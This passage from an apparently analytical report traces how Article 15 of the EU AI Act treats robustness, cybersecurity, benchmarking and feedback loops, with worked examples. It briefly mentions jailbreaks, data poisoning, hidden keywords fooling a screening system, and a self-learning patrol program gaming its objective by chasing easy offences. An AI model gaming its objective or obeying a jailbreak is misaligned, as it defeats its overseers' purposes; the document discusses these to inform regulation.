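Machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for both kinds of problem. Non-adversarial robustness means a model keeps performing well when its data shifts or contains noise, and adversarial robustness means it withstands inputs someone has altered on purpose. Nolte and colleagues match the first with paragraph 4 and the second with paragraph 5. A company that reads a research paper on "robust" image recognition therefore has to check which kind it covers, because good results on adversarial examples are evidence about cybersecurity under the Act.

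There is a good technical reason to separate faults from attacks. Suppose that one in 10,000 patterns of dirt on a stop sign makes a car's camera system misread it. If dirt lands at random, the system misreads about 0.01% of dirty signs, which may be acceptable. But an attacker with his own copy of the system can test patterns until he finds one that works, then paint it on every sign in town. Tests on randomly chosen dirty signs therefore give a good estimate of the accidental risk but very little information about the deliberate one.

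Nolte and colleagues match the paragraphs to research terms only as a simplified guide, and the paragraphs are broader than those terms. Paragraph 4 also covers faults unrelated to machine learning, such as a loose cable. Paragraph 5 covers confidentiality attacks, in which the model may give the right answer every time. Nolte and colleagues would also put jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety rules, under paragraph 5.

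The two duties also overlap in practice. When a supplier trains its model to recognise partly covered signs, the model becomes less sensitive to both snow and stickers. After an accident, investigators may not be able to tell whether a mark on the sign was vandalism or wear. If the two paragraphs set different standards, the supplier's legal position would depend on which it was, even though the model's weakness is the same in both cases.

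Within paragraph 5, a provider also has to know which weaknesses are specific to AI, because the list of attacks applies only to those. Nolte and colleagues propose a thought experiment in which the provider replaces the AI model with a program that follows rules written by people, and treats a weakness as specific to AI if it disappears.

This test works for data poisoning, since a program that does not learn has no training data to poison. It works less well for the job applicant who hides keywords in white text, because the result depends on which simple rule one imagines in place of the AI. The trick would also work on a rule that counts keywords, so the weakness would not be specific to AI, but it would fail on a rule that counts only years of experience, which would make the weakness specific to AI. The general duty to resist attacks applies in either case.

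### The conflict with the Cybersecurity Act

Nolte and colleagues object that the split clashes with the EU's existing definition of cybersecurity. The Cybersecurity Act defines it as the activities necessary to protect information systems, their users and other people from cyber threats. A cyber threat is any circumstance, event or action that could harm them, whether or not anyone intends it. One explicit aim of certification under that law is to protect data against accidental loss. They argue that the AI Act "artificially splits" this concept by moving accidents to robustness.

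They are right about the definitions, but the consequences seem limited. If a burst pipe destroys the server that runs a high-risk system, this counts as a cybersecurity problem under the Cybersecurity Act but a robustness problem under the AI Act. The provider has to prepare for it in either case, because the AI Act sets out both duties in the same article, in separate paragraphs.

The broader definition, if applied literally to Article 15, would also make the hospital's purchase of a new scanner a cyber threat, because the purchase is an event that adversely affects an information system. Nearly everything in paragraph 4 would then count as cybersecurity, leaving little reason to list robustness separately. The legislators named both and described them in different words, so they presumably meant different things.

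The objection matters most for certificates. Suppose a provider has a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act showing that its backups protect against accidental data loss. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, certified systems are presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. That presumption could cover the part of paragraph 4 that deals with data loss if the Cybersecurity Act's definition applies, but under the AI Act's own division between faults and attacks, the provider would have to show separately that its backups work.

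Even here the damage is small because, as Nolte and colleagues note, a certificate counts only as far as it covers the requirements in question. A certificate for backups cannot show that a classifier works with a new scanner, whichever definition applies. But the question of which definition applies will come up more often now that compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, which uses the same broad definition, also counts towards Article 15.

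The words "unauthorised third parties" may leave a more serious gap. An employee who poisons his own company's training data is arguably not a third party, and his act is not an error or fault in the everyday sense. Engineers in dependable computing would call it a malicious fault and deal with it like any other fault. A court could do the same by reading "faults" broadly, but the drafters do not seem to have considered this situation.

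### Parliament's general principles and Recital 27

Parliament also wanted to put the expert group's principles into the law. It proposed a new Article 4a, under which everyone covered by the Act would make their best efforts to follow six general principles when developing or using any AI system, including "technical robustness and safety". Parliament defined this principle to include both robustness when unintended problems occur and resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance for unlawful purposes. This brought faults and attacks back together, two years after the Commission had separated them.

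The article would have changed little in practice. Providers of high-risk systems would have satisfied the principles by meeting the detailed requirements, including Article 15. Parliament stated that the principles created no new obligations for other systems. A company making a music recommender would have had to try to make it robust, but it would have been unclear exactly what that involved.

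The negotiators dropped Article 4a and moved most of its content to Recital 27, where technical robustness still includes resilience against attacks. Nolte and colleagues regard this as a remnant of the 2019 guidelines. The name and the general idea do come from the guidelines, but the definition is more recent. Recital 27 lists all seven of the expert group's requirements and defines all but accountability, the one requirement missing from Parliament's list.

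The phrase about altering a system's "use or performance" appears in the leaked draft's paragraph on security and does not come from the guidelines either. The Commission had turned part of the expert group's principle into a legal duty, and Parliament used the wording of that duty to define the principle. In Recital 27, the legislators then presented the result as an account of the 2019 guidelines.

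The inconsistency should do little harm for high-risk systems, because the Court of Justice has held that a recital cannot override an article, and Recital 27 itself leaves the binding requirements unchanged. It matters more for the voluntary codes of conduct that providers of other AI systems may adopt, because the legislators wanted those codes to be based on the seven principles. The maker of the music recommender could follow such a code and treat faults and attacks as a single subject, as the expert group did in 2018.

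## How the benchmarking paragraph was added

The 2021 proposal required an appropriate level of robustness but did not specify how to measure it. In 2022 a member of the European Parliament proposed a new European authority on benchmarking to fill this gap. The idea weakened at almost every later stage, and under Article 15(2) of the final Act the Commission only has to encourage others to develop benchmarks.

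A benchmark is a fixed test that different people can repeat and compare. For an AI system, it usually consists of test cases with known answers and a rule for scoring the results. Robustness is harder to benchmark than accuracy because it involves a comparison. If *M* is some measure of performance, then the simplest measure of robustness is

drop in performance = *M*(familiar data) − *M*(changed data)

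Article 15 does not specify *M*, how to change the data or how large a drop is acceptable, so someone has to decide each of these.

### Measurement before the amendment

The expert group's guidelines advised testers to use more than one metric and proposed quality-of-service indicators, which could cover algorithm training and testing as well as ordinary software qualities such as reliability and ease of maintenance. But the group named no metric for robustness. The Commission promised "a clear benchmark" in the White Paper, and by 2021 it had handed that task to the standards bodies.

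The 2021 proposal did contain other rules on measurement. Article 9 required providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds they had set beforehand. Article 13 required the instructions for use to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for which the provider had tested the system, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. Annex IV required providers to record the metrics in the technical documentation. All three rules let the provider choose the metric, so companies with similar products could publish figures that were not comparable.

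Article 41 allowed the Commission to write "common specifications" itself if harmonised standards did not exist or were insufficient. This was the only clause that could have produced an official way of measuring robustness without the standards bodies, and the Commission did not have to use it.

### How the choice of metric changes the result

Suppose a program screens 1,000 people for a disease, and 50 of them are ill. The supplier tests the program on data similar to its training data, then on data from a clinic with different equipment.

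| | Familiar data | Shifted data | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | −20 |
| False alarms | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Accuracy (share of all people classified correctly) | 95% | 94% | −1 point |
| Sensitivity (share of ill people found) | 80% | 40% | −40 points |
| Specificity (share of healthy people cleared) | 95.8% | 96.8% | +1 point |
| Precision (share of alarms that are correct) | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
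| Balanced accuracy (average of sensitivity and specificity) | 87.9% | 68.4% | −19.5 points |

If a rule allowed a drop of up to five points, this program would pass on accuracy and fail on sensitivity. It would seem to have improved if judged by specificity alone, because it raises fewer false alarms. All three figures are correct, and a supplier who is free to choose will be tempted to publish the most flattering one.

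As with the hospital's new scanner, accuracy doesn't show the missed cases because it counts every mistake equally. The program misses 20 more ill people but raises 10 fewer false alarms, so total mistakes only rise from 50 to 60. A program that declared everyone healthy would be right 95% of the time, making it as accurate as the real program on familiar data and more accurate on shifted data.

Missing an illness is usually worse than raising a false alarm. If one missed case is as bad as *w* false alarms, the total harm is

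familiar data: 10*w* + 40

shifted data: 30*w* + 30

With *w* = 1, the harm rises from 50 to 60, which corresponds to the one-point drop in accuracy. With *w* = 20, it rises from 240 to 630. The right value of *w* depends on how dangerous the disease is and what a false alarm leads to, so statisticians cannot choose it alone.

The test population also matters. If 500 of the 1,000 people were ill and the program made mistakes at the same rates as before, its accuracy would fall from about 88% to 68%. The program and the metric are the same, but now the drop is obvious. A useful benchmark therefore has to fix both the test data and the metric.

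### The proposal for a European authority

Eva Maydell, a centre-right Bulgarian member, drafted the position of Parliament's industry committee as its rapporteur. The committee was advising the two committees in charge of the AI Act. Her text, the European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), is dated 3 March 2022.

Maydell proposed adding a paragraph 1a to Article 15. It would have the European Artificial Intelligence Board, a planned body of national supervisors, "work to set up a common European authority on benchmarking". The authority would bring together national metrology and benchmarking authorities and deal with how to measure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It could be a separate European Benchmarking Institute or a subgroup of the Board. The models Maydell named were LNE, France's national metrology and testing laboratory,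 and a software measurement group at NIST, the US standards institute.

In a note under the amendment, she explained that Article 15 called for appropriate levels, but "one big gap exists", because there were no relevant accuracy metrics at European level to guide developers. This is slightly inexact, since the metrics in the table above are old and well known, but Europe had not agreed on which of them to use for which product. She mentioned only accuracy metrics, although the gap was larger for robustness, where people also have to agree on how to change the data.

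Maydell argued that standards organisations set the standard, but benchmarking organisations are needed to establish how to meet and measure it. The two jobs overlap, since many technical standards contain test methods, but a benchmark needs more upkeep than a standard. To benchmark models on medical images, someone would have to collect scans from many types of machine, get doctors to agree on the diagnoses, and keep the scans secret so that suppliers cannot train their models on them. They would also have to add scans from new machines every few years. A permanent laboratory can do this much more easily than a committee that meets to draft a document.

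The new authority would also have helped companies, which was one of Maydell's main aims. She wanted high standards for accuracy and robustness but a "practical and pragmatic approach" to reaching them, with clearer guidelines and simpler tools, especially for small firms. Elsewhere in Article 15, she proposed lowering the required level to what was "reasonably expected" and making measures against AI-specific attacks optional. The phrase "as resilient as possible" also comes from her draft. Together, her amendments would have moved some of the work on robustness from companies to public bodies.

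### From an authority to guidance

The committee adopted its position on 14 June 2022 with 61 votes in favour. It kept "as resilient as possible" but rejected the other two reductions and dropped the new authority. Under the amended paragraph in the European Parliament's *Opinion of the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy* (2022), the Board would bring together the national authorities and provide "non-binding guidance" on measurement.

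The committee did not explain the change. The introduction to its opinion still calls for a common European authority, as in Maydell's draft, so presumably nobody updated it after the members settled on something weaker. Two plausible objections to a new EU body are its cost and its overlap with the standards organisations, and guidance from an existing board largely avoids both.

The committee also proposed moving cybersecurity into a separate paragraph, which would have involved ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This made it unclear whether the paragraph on accuracy and robustness still covered tests with adversarial examples, and so whether those tests count as robustness benchmarks.

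Two of the committee's additions to Recital 49 would have helped with the screening program. The committee said metrics should be defined mainly to reduce a system's risks and negative effects, which would favour sensitivity over accuracy. It also warned that a declared level of accuracy, such as the supplier's 95% at the time of sale, does not prove that the system will stay that accurate, so providers need methods for maintaining accuracy during use.

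The full European Parliament kept most of this in June 2023. The text of its amendments, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), moves the task from the Board to a new AI Office, which was to bring together international as well as national authorities. The guidance remained non-binding.

Parliament also added a separate article on benchmarking, Article 58a, which required the AI Office and the "European authorities on benchmarking" to develop guidance and practical means for measuring AI systems, at reasonable cost and together with international partners. The article particularly emphasized foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, which had become a major political subject since Maydell's draft. It awkwardly referred to European benchmarking authorities as if Article 15 had created them, although Parliament had already given up that idea.

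### From guidance to encouragement

The member states' governments had not included a benchmarking paragraph in the Council's text of Article 15. The negotiators therefore settled on a compromise between Parliament's guidance and having no such paragraph.

| Text | Who has to act | Task | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Nobody | None | None |
| Maydell's draft, March 2022 | AI Board | Work to set up a European benchmarking authority | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity |
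| Committee opinion, June 2022 | AI Board | Bring authorities together and give non-binding guidance | Accuracy, robustness |
| Council text, December 2022 | Nobody | None | None |
| Parliament text, June 2023 | AI Office | The same, plus a separate article on developing benchmarks | Accuracy, robustness |
| AI Act, 2024 | Commission | Encourage, "as appropriate", the development of benchmarks and measurement methods | Accuracy, robustness and other relevant performance metrics |

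In an early copy of the agreed text, the paragraph still has Maydell's number, 1a. It became paragraph 2 when the lawyers renumbered the article. Parliament's separate article on benchmarking disappeared. Such negotiations are private, so it is hard to know who objected to the guidance or why.

The change in the task matters much more than the change from the AI Office to the Commission, because the AI Office that the EU eventually created is part of the Commission. Under Parliament's text, a supplier could have expected an official document on how to measure robustness, even if following it was voluntary, but now the supplier can only expect the Commission to encourage someone to write one.

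The Commission "shall" encourage the development of benchmarks, so the duty is formally binding, but it requires very little. The words "as appropriate" let the Commission decide which benchmarks to encourage and when, and a research grant, a workshop or a competition would probably be enough. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not require anyone to finish a benchmark. If someone does finish one, providers do not have to use it, and a good score would not give them a presumption of conformity unless a harmonised standard or a common specification included the benchmark. The score could still be useful evidence of the state of the art, which Article 8 requires providers to take into account.

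The final paragraph is broader than Parliament's version in that it adds "any other relevant performance metrics". This could cover calibration, or even resistance to adversarial examples, which the committee had left out. Benchmarks are also new, since Parliament's Article 15 had mentioned only guidance on measurement. With a stronger verb, the final text could have been better than Parliament's.

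Recital 74 of the Act connects the paragraph with the EU's laws on measuring instruments, such as scales and petrol pumps. An inspector can test a petrol pump by filling a can of exactly known volume, and the law specifies how large the error may be. Robustness has no unit like the litre and no agreed limit. Someone has to create a reference measure for it before anyone can inspect a screening program in the same way, which is roughly the job Maydell had in mind for her authority.

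### Robustness standards in late 2026

The Commission has mostly tried to solve the measurement problem through standards. It asked CEN and CENELEC for them in May 2023, before Parliament voted on its amendments. According to the European Parliament's research service, the standards bodies missed deadlines of April and August 2025.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards lists accuracy and robustness as separate items. In its request for the standards, the Commission asked for suitable tools and metrics for accuracy, where justified. For robustness, it asked for specifications that account for errors, faults, inconsistencies and feedback loops, but did not ask for metrics. The committees can still include them, and it is hard to see how a robustness standard could be useful without them.

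The committees first tried to cover accuracy and robustness in one document. Work on the combined part began on 15 May 2025, according to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN. The comment period on a draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Serbian standards body ISS's entry for the same document, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025).

The combined part had disappeared by July 2026, when Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list of major projects from Luxembourg's standards portal, showed its number assigned to a document on transparency and included no European project devoted to robustness. On 4 August two new projects began, one on accuracy and one on robustness. DIN lists both as parts of the same series. The experts can presumably reuse some of the earlier draft. But the split creates a new difficulty, because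 robustness is usually measured as a change in some accuracy metric. If the two documents recommend different metrics, the screening program could meet one standard and fail the other.

Until these documents are ready, providers have little European material to work with. *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) gives background on existing methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. It is an international report that CEN and CENELEC adopted without changes. As a technical report, it sets no requirements, so providers cannot use it to judge whether a 40-point drop in sensitivity is too much.

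In November 2025, *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper on robustness standards under the Act, described this report as the only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted. The paper criticised the report as highly generic and limited to neural networks, although the Act also covers other kinds of AI. It argued that generic guidance leaves providers with too much to interpret and may lead them to apply the requirement arbitrarily. The screening example supports this, since two careful suppliers could choose different metrics and reach opposite conclusions about the same program.

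Another part of the international series, ISO/IEC 24029-3, will explain how to assess neural networks with statistical methods. These methods can test a model on a wide range of possible inputs instead of a few examples its developers thought of. *Lost in Vagueness* expects the new part to include tests and metrics but doubts that a single document can be detailed enough for every context. The doubt is probably justified, because a hospital and a bank may be able to use the same statistical method but need different test data and limits.

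Work on some related subjects is further along. CEN and CENELEC sent *prEN 18282* (2026), the draft standard on cybersecurity, out for public enquiry in May 2026, so official guidance on attacks may arrive before guidance on faults. Portail Qualité's list also includes unfinished standards on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and language systems, and on measuring the performance of classifiers such as the screening program. These could settle which metrics to use, though not how to shift the data.

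The standards bodies have tried to speed up their work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (ETUC, 2025) describes a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments on drafts. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a faster procedure, which they called exceptional and temporary. If a draft does well in the public enquiry, they can publish it without a further formal vote.

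The standard on quality management took about a year to go from public enquiry to harmonised standard. It was about to enter its enquiry in late October 2025. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026), and it became a harmonised standard in October. At the same speed, the robustness standard would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026 to be ready when Article 15 starts to apply to the uses in Annex III on 2 December 2027. That looks ambitious because the project restarted only in August.

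The Commission could write common specifications if the standards are too late. The final Act allows this only under certain conditions, one of which is that the standards bodies have missed their deadline, and they have. Common specifications would give providers the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard, but the Commission would have to resolve questions about metrics, test data and acceptable drops in performance that the standards committees have not yet answered.

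Article 15(2) puts little pressure on the Commission to act sooner. Article 15 does not yet apply, so the Commission can argue that its duty to encourage benchmarks also begins in December 2027. Suppliers of CV-sorting programs and other Annex III systems will need those benchmarks on the same day. The supplier of the screening program would have until 2 August 2028, because disease-screening software is normally a medical device, covered by Annex I.

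## How the feedback-loop rule was written and amended

The last part of Article 15(4) covers feedback loops, in which an AI system changes the data it later receives. A benchmark doesn't reproduce this effect because its test data is fixed. The rule applies to systems that continue to learn after release. The Commission wrote the first version of the rule in 2021, and the Council rewrote most of it in 2022.

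### One patrol and two districts

Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but the police records start with 6 crimes in the first and 4 in the second, perhaps by chance. Each day a program sends the only patrol to the district with more recorded crimes. Wherever the patrol goes, it has a 10% chance of recording a crime.

The first district is always ahead, so it gets the patrol every day, and nobody looks for crime in the second. After *n* days the expected records are 6 + 0.1*n* in the first district and still 4 in the second. The first district's share of them is

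share = (6 + 0.1*n*) / (10 + 0.1*n*)

After 100 days the expected records are 16 and 4, so the first district's share has risen from 60% to 80%. After a year it is about 91%. Crime has not changed, but the records make the first district look far more dangerous.

The loop arises because the program determines where its own data are collected and then uses them as if they measured crime fairly. If the patrol alternated between the districts, each would gain an expected 5 records in 100 days, bringing the totals to 11 and 9. The first district's share would fall to 55%, closer to the true 50%.

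### Research on feedback loops

Researchers had studied this problem in policing before the expert group began its work. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac took an algorithm published by the developers of PredPol, a program that forecast crime for American police forces, and applied it to police records of drug crimes in Oakland, California.

Police records can't show the crimes that police miss, so Lum and Isaac needed another estimate of where people used drugs. They built an artificial population of Oakland from census data and combined this with a national survey on drug use. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, while the police records were concentrated in poorer and mostly non-white neighbourhoods. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those neighbourhoods, targeting black residents at about twice the rate of white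 residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

To simulate the loop, the researchers then assumed that police would record 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them. The algorithm gave those places a steadily higher probability of crime. No police force took part in the experiment. Drug crime is also especially prone to this loop because police discover most of it themselves, whereas victims usually report burglaries.

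*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler, Neville and colleagues, 2018) explained the effect mathematically. In its model, an urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball, puts it back and sends the patrol to the district of that colour. If the patrol records a crime, the urn gets another ball of the same colour.

With 6 balls for the first district and 4 for the second, this method is less extreme than the one in the example, because the second district gets the patrol on about 40% of days. If crime is equal, the first district's expected share stays at 60% and nothing corrects it toward 50%. In any single run, its actual share drifts and settles at a random value. If one district has even slightly more crime, its share eventually approaches 100%.

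Ensign and colleagues also found that giving less weight to discoveries in places the patrol visits often corrects the loop. If the first district has 80% of the balls, a crime recorded there adds a ball only 20% of the time, while one recorded in the second district adds a ball 80% of the time. The shares of balls then approach the true crime rates. Without such a correction, reports from residents weaken the loop but do not remove it. The correction requires the patrol to visit both districts, so it would not help the program in the example.

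Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues (2020) studied a more general problem in *Performative Prediction*, in which a prediction changes the outcome it is meant to predict. Credit is a good example. Suppose 10% of a group of borrowers would default anyway. The bank charges more interest when it predicts more defaults, and the higher interest makes some borrowers default who otherwise would not. If *r* is the predicted rate and *s* measures how strongly borrowers react, then

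actual default rate = 10% + *s* × *r*

With *s* = 0.5, a prediction of 10% leads to a default rate of 15%. The bank retrains its model on the new data and predicts 15%, which leads to a default rate of 17.5%. With further retraining, the predictions settle at 20%, which matches the actual default rate, although half of those defaults happen only because of the prediction. If *s* is 1 or more, the predictions keep rising until everyone defaults.

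Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Repeated retraining settles at a stable point if

*ε* < *γ* / *β*

where *ε* measures how strongly the data react to a change in the model, and *γ* and *β* describe the shape of the function that scores the model's errors. With the usual squared error, the condition in the bank example becomes *s* < 1. They also simulated credit scoring with applicants who adjusted their data to get a better score. Retraining settled when the applicants reacted weakly but not when they reacted strongly.

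All three papers were available before the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The drafts of Article 15 do not cite research, so they give no direct evidence that the drafters used any of the papers.

### Forerunners in the guidelines and ALTAI

The expert group's 2019 warning about malicious data singled out self-learning systems, but it was about sabotage. In the patrol example, nobody is malicious and every record is accurate, so the warning and the later rule have little in common except that both apply to systems that keep learning.

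Two questions in ALTAI come closer. Under accuracy, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asked whether a system's operation can "invalidate the data or assumptions it was trained on" and what harm this might cause. This fits the bank well, because its model assumes that a borrower's risk does not depend on the prediction, and using the model makes that assumption false. The question applies to every AI system, whether or not it keeps learning.

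The other question, under reliability, is whether the system uses online continual learning, meaning it keeps learning from new data while in use. If so, developers should consider whether it might learn "novel or unusual methods to score well on its objective function". This is a different problem from a feedback loop. For example, a patrol program that earns points for every recorded crime might learn to raise its score by sending officers wherever minor offences are easiest to find, without making anyone safer.

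Elsewhere in ALTAI, the group asked about special oversight of self-learning systems and about procedures to avoid "creating or reinforcing unfair bias". The Commission's 2021 rule seems to combine the mechanism from the accuracy question, the concern about bias from the fairness section, and the narrower scope of the question on continual learning. If the Commission worked from ALTAI, it chose the wrong scope, because the accuracy question was not limited to systems that keep learning.

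### Four versions of the rule

Every version of the rule begins with the condition that the system continues to learn after a company sells it or someone starts using it, but the rest of the rule changed considerably.

| Text | What developers must do | Description of the loop | Manipulated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 proposal | Ensure that possibly biased outputs are "duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures" | Outputs "used as an input for future operations" | Not mentioned |
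| Council text, December 2022 | "Eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk; the end of the sentence is garbled | Possibly biased outputs "influencing input for future operations" | Not mentioned |
| Parliament text, June 2023 | As in the 2021 proposal | As in the Council text | Also covers "malicious manipulation of inputs used in learning during operation" |
| AI Act, 2024 | "Eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk, and ensure that any loops are "duly addressed" | As in the Council text | Not mentioned |

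The change from "used as" to "influencing" came from the French government, which drafted the compromise texts in early 2022 as holder of the Presidency of the Council of the European Union. The Council circulated the French draft on 13 January 2022, with a note explaining that the change was meant to cover feedback loops "and their indirect effects". Parliament used the same verb seventeen months later.

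This small change made the rule much more useful. Read literally, the 2021 wording covers only systems whose output itself goes back in as an input, such as a translation program that learns from its own translations. It doesn't cover the patrol program, whose output, an instruction to visit the first district, only influences its later input, an officer's record of a crime.

By December 2022 the sentence had also reversed cause and effect. Biased outputs resulted from a feedback loop in the 2021 proposal, but they start the loop in the later versions. In theory, this leaves out systems that start out fair. If both districts began with 5 records and the program chose between them at random on the first day, its first output would not be biased. But as soon as the patrol recorded a crime, one district would get every later visit, so the difference hardly matters in practice.

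The Council also introduced the phrase "eliminate or reduce". It is missing from the Council's second compromise text of July 2022, which survives in a Council of the EU document with Italy's comments, but appears in the negotiating position that the governments adopted that December (Council of the EU, 2022). According to a Council cover note, the Czech Presidency redrafted Articles 1 to 29 for a meeting on 22 September. The next draft, which the Council circulated on 19 October, lists no changes to Article 15, so the phrase most likely dates from the September redraft.

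The Czech drafters may have borrowed this wording from Article 9, on risk management, which already called for the "elimination or reduction" of risks "as far as possible" through design and development. It made the rule stricter. The 2021 proposal would have let a company leave a loop in place and correct its effects with appropriate measures, but the Council text required the company to try to prevent the loop first.

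The Council rewrote the sentence but left its old ending in place, which produced an ungrammatical requirement that developers reduce the risk of biased outputs influencing input "are duly addressed with appropriate mitigation measures". The negotiators accepted the broken sentence, and an early copy of the agreed text still contains it. Before publication, someone repaired it by turning the leftover words into a separate duty, so a company that has reduced the risk as far as it can must still deal with any feedback loops that occur.

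The agreed version of the rule left out Parliament's addition on manipulated inputs, which is part of amendment 327 in EUR-Lex, the database of EU law. In a November 2023 comparison of the drafts, the Council of the European Union marked the agreed version as based on its own text. Parliament's addition was closer than any other part of any version to the expert group's 2019 warning about malicious data.

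Little was lost by leaving out Parliament's wording, because the paragraph on cybersecurity already covers data poisoning. If a system learns while in use, its inputs become training data, as when a spam filter learns from a spammer's clicks. Parliament's wording would also have put a kind of attack back into the paragraph on faults.

In its comments on the July 2022 draft, Italy wanted certain biometric identification systems to log every change that self-learning makes to the algorithm. It did not object to the feedback-loop rule itself. The Council left the logging requirement out of its December text. Such a log would have been useful for other systems too. With one, an inspector could have found out when the patrol program began to favour one district and how quickly.

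### Daily learning, yearly retraining and no updates

How far the final rule covers the patrol program depends on how the program learns. The table is for a program that always sends the patrol to the district with the larger share in its model.

| | Learns daily | Retrained yearly | Never updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days on which the first district gets the patrol, out of 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
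| Expected records after 100 days | 16 and 4 | 16 and 4 | 16 and 4 |
| First district's share in the model after 100 days | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| The same after one year, including any retraining | 91% | 91% | 60% |
| Does it "continue to learn"? | Yes | Debatable | No |
| Does the final rule cover it? | Yes | Uncertain | No |

In all three cases, the first district gets every patrol and the second gets none, so residents would notice no difference, but the supplier's legal position changes completely.

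If the program learns daily, the Council, Parliament and final wordings all cover it, while the 2021 wording covers it only if read generously. The supplier could satisfy the final version fairly easily by sending the patrol to the second district one day in ten and comparing crimes per visit instead of total crimes. In 100 days the patrol would be expected to record 9 crimes on 90 visits to the first district and 1 crime on 10 visits to the second, a rate of 10% in both. One crime is very little evidence, so the comparison would take longer than 100 days to become reliable, but it would make the program's mistake detectable.

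The rule is hardest to apply to yearly retraining because the Act does not define "continue to learn". Nolte and colleagues take the phrase to mean online learning, in which a model updates itself continuously from a stream of data. A model that the supplier retrains once a year and delivers as a new version would then fall outside the rule, even though after a year it has learned the same thing as a model updated daily. One could reply that the rule refers to systems rather than models, and that a system with regular updates does continue to learn. This reading fits the rule's purpose better, because otherwise a supplier could avoid the rule by saving up new records and retraining once a month.

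None of the four wordings covers the program if its model never updates, even if it reads the latest records each morning. Its outputs then influence its inputs as the rule describes, but the rule does not apply because the model does not learn. The distorted records can also cause problems later, for instance if the police buy a new program and the supplier trains it on them.

Article 15 might not apply to the patrol program, because the law-enforcement uses listed in Annex III involve assessing people, and this program assesses places. It does apply to the bank's model, because scoring people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use.

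### Recital 67 and the rule on data

Recital 67 also discusses feedback loops, but in connection with data quality. As Nolte and colleagues note, it describes them as cases in which a system's outputs influence its inputs in future operations, which matches the usual meaning in machine learning. The description is not limited to systems that continue to learn.

The recital explains Article 10, which requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases that could endanger people's health, safety or rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The final version of the article requires particular attention to cases where outputs influence later inputs. The Council text of Article 10 did not contain this requirement, so lawmakers added it after December 2022.

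Article 10 largely closes the gap for yearly retraining. When the supplier of the patrol program prepares new training data, it must check them for bias and take measures against any it finds. The expected records after a year are 42.5 and 4, and a supplier who asks why they differ so much should soon discover that the patrol never visited the second district. Article 10 does less for a program that never updates, because the supplier checks the data only once, before the sale, when the records are 6 and 4 and the program has not yet influenced them.

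### The dispute over the rule's scope

The two main objections to the rule in Article 15(4) are that it applies only to systems that keep learning and that it mentions only biased outputs. Nolte and colleagues accept that feedback loops can also affect fixed models, because the models' outputs change the world while the models stay the same. They reply that these loops can make a model less accurate, so providers may still have to address them under the general duty in Article 15(1).

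This reply works if the bank never updates its model. If the model predicts a default rate of 10% and the actual rate is 15%, the bank will see the error as soon as it checks its figures. It would then have to correct the model to keep it accurate.

But the reply fails if the bank retrains the model, as most companies would. The prediction rises to 20%, which matches the actual default rate, so the model is perfectly accurate. Article 15(1) then gives the bank no reason to change anything, even though its borrowers default twice as often as they would have without the model.

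The accuracy requirement in Article 15(1) also fails to catch the problem with the patrol program. The program predicts crime in the first district and the patrol goes only there, so all the new records come from that district and always match the prediction. Article 15(1) would help only if the provider checked the program against independent evidence, such as a survey asking residents of both districts whether they had been victims of crime. Article 15 does not specify what kind of data a provider must use to measure accuracy.

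The word "biased" causes a similar difficulty because the Act does not define bias. Statisticians call a prediction biased if it is systematically too high or too low, and the bank's prediction of 20% is neither. Lawyers usually call a system biased if it treats some group unfairly. The bank's model might be biased in this sense if the borrowers were mostly from one ethnic group, but the same loop could equally affect a random selection of customers.

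Some harmful feedback loops involve no unfairness. A traffic control system might divert every car to the emptiest road, fill it, and then divert them all back, delaying everyone, whatever group they belong to.

The rule covers "possibly" biased outputs. Because a company can rarely rule out bias in advance, the word could be read as requiring it to look for loops in almost any system that keeps learning. This reading is reasonable, but it stretches the rule quite far and does not cover systems that do not keep learning.

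The emphasis on bias also has a practical drawback. Nolte and colleagues point out that researchers usually study biased outputs in feedback loops as a question of fairness, and that fairness and robustness have separate research communities. A supplier that assigns all of Article 15 to its robustness engineers may therefore have nobody who knows the work of Lum and Isaac or Ensign and colleagues.

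The Act also requires providers to monitor their high-risk systems after sale. A recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes this monitoring as key to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn, but the duty covers fixed systems too. Monitoring is probably the best protection against the loops that Article 15(4) leaves out, as long as the provider collects the right data, which for the patrol program would mean data from the district where the patrol never goes.

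## What technical advice the drafters had

The drafts of Article 15 cite no research, so one has to infer what the drafters knew from the advice they received. Besides consultation responses, they had technical advice from the expert group, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), which is the Commission's in-house science service, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It is harder to show that they used this advice, but a phrase in the 2021 proposal very probably comes from the JRC.

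### The members of the expert group

The European Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members* set out plans for a group of up to 30 people. The Commission wanted experience in AI or a related field and named more than a dozen such fields, including law, ethics, neuroscience, and arts and media. It did not name cybersecurity or safety engineering, though the general word "technological" could cover both. Members got their travel expenses but no pay.

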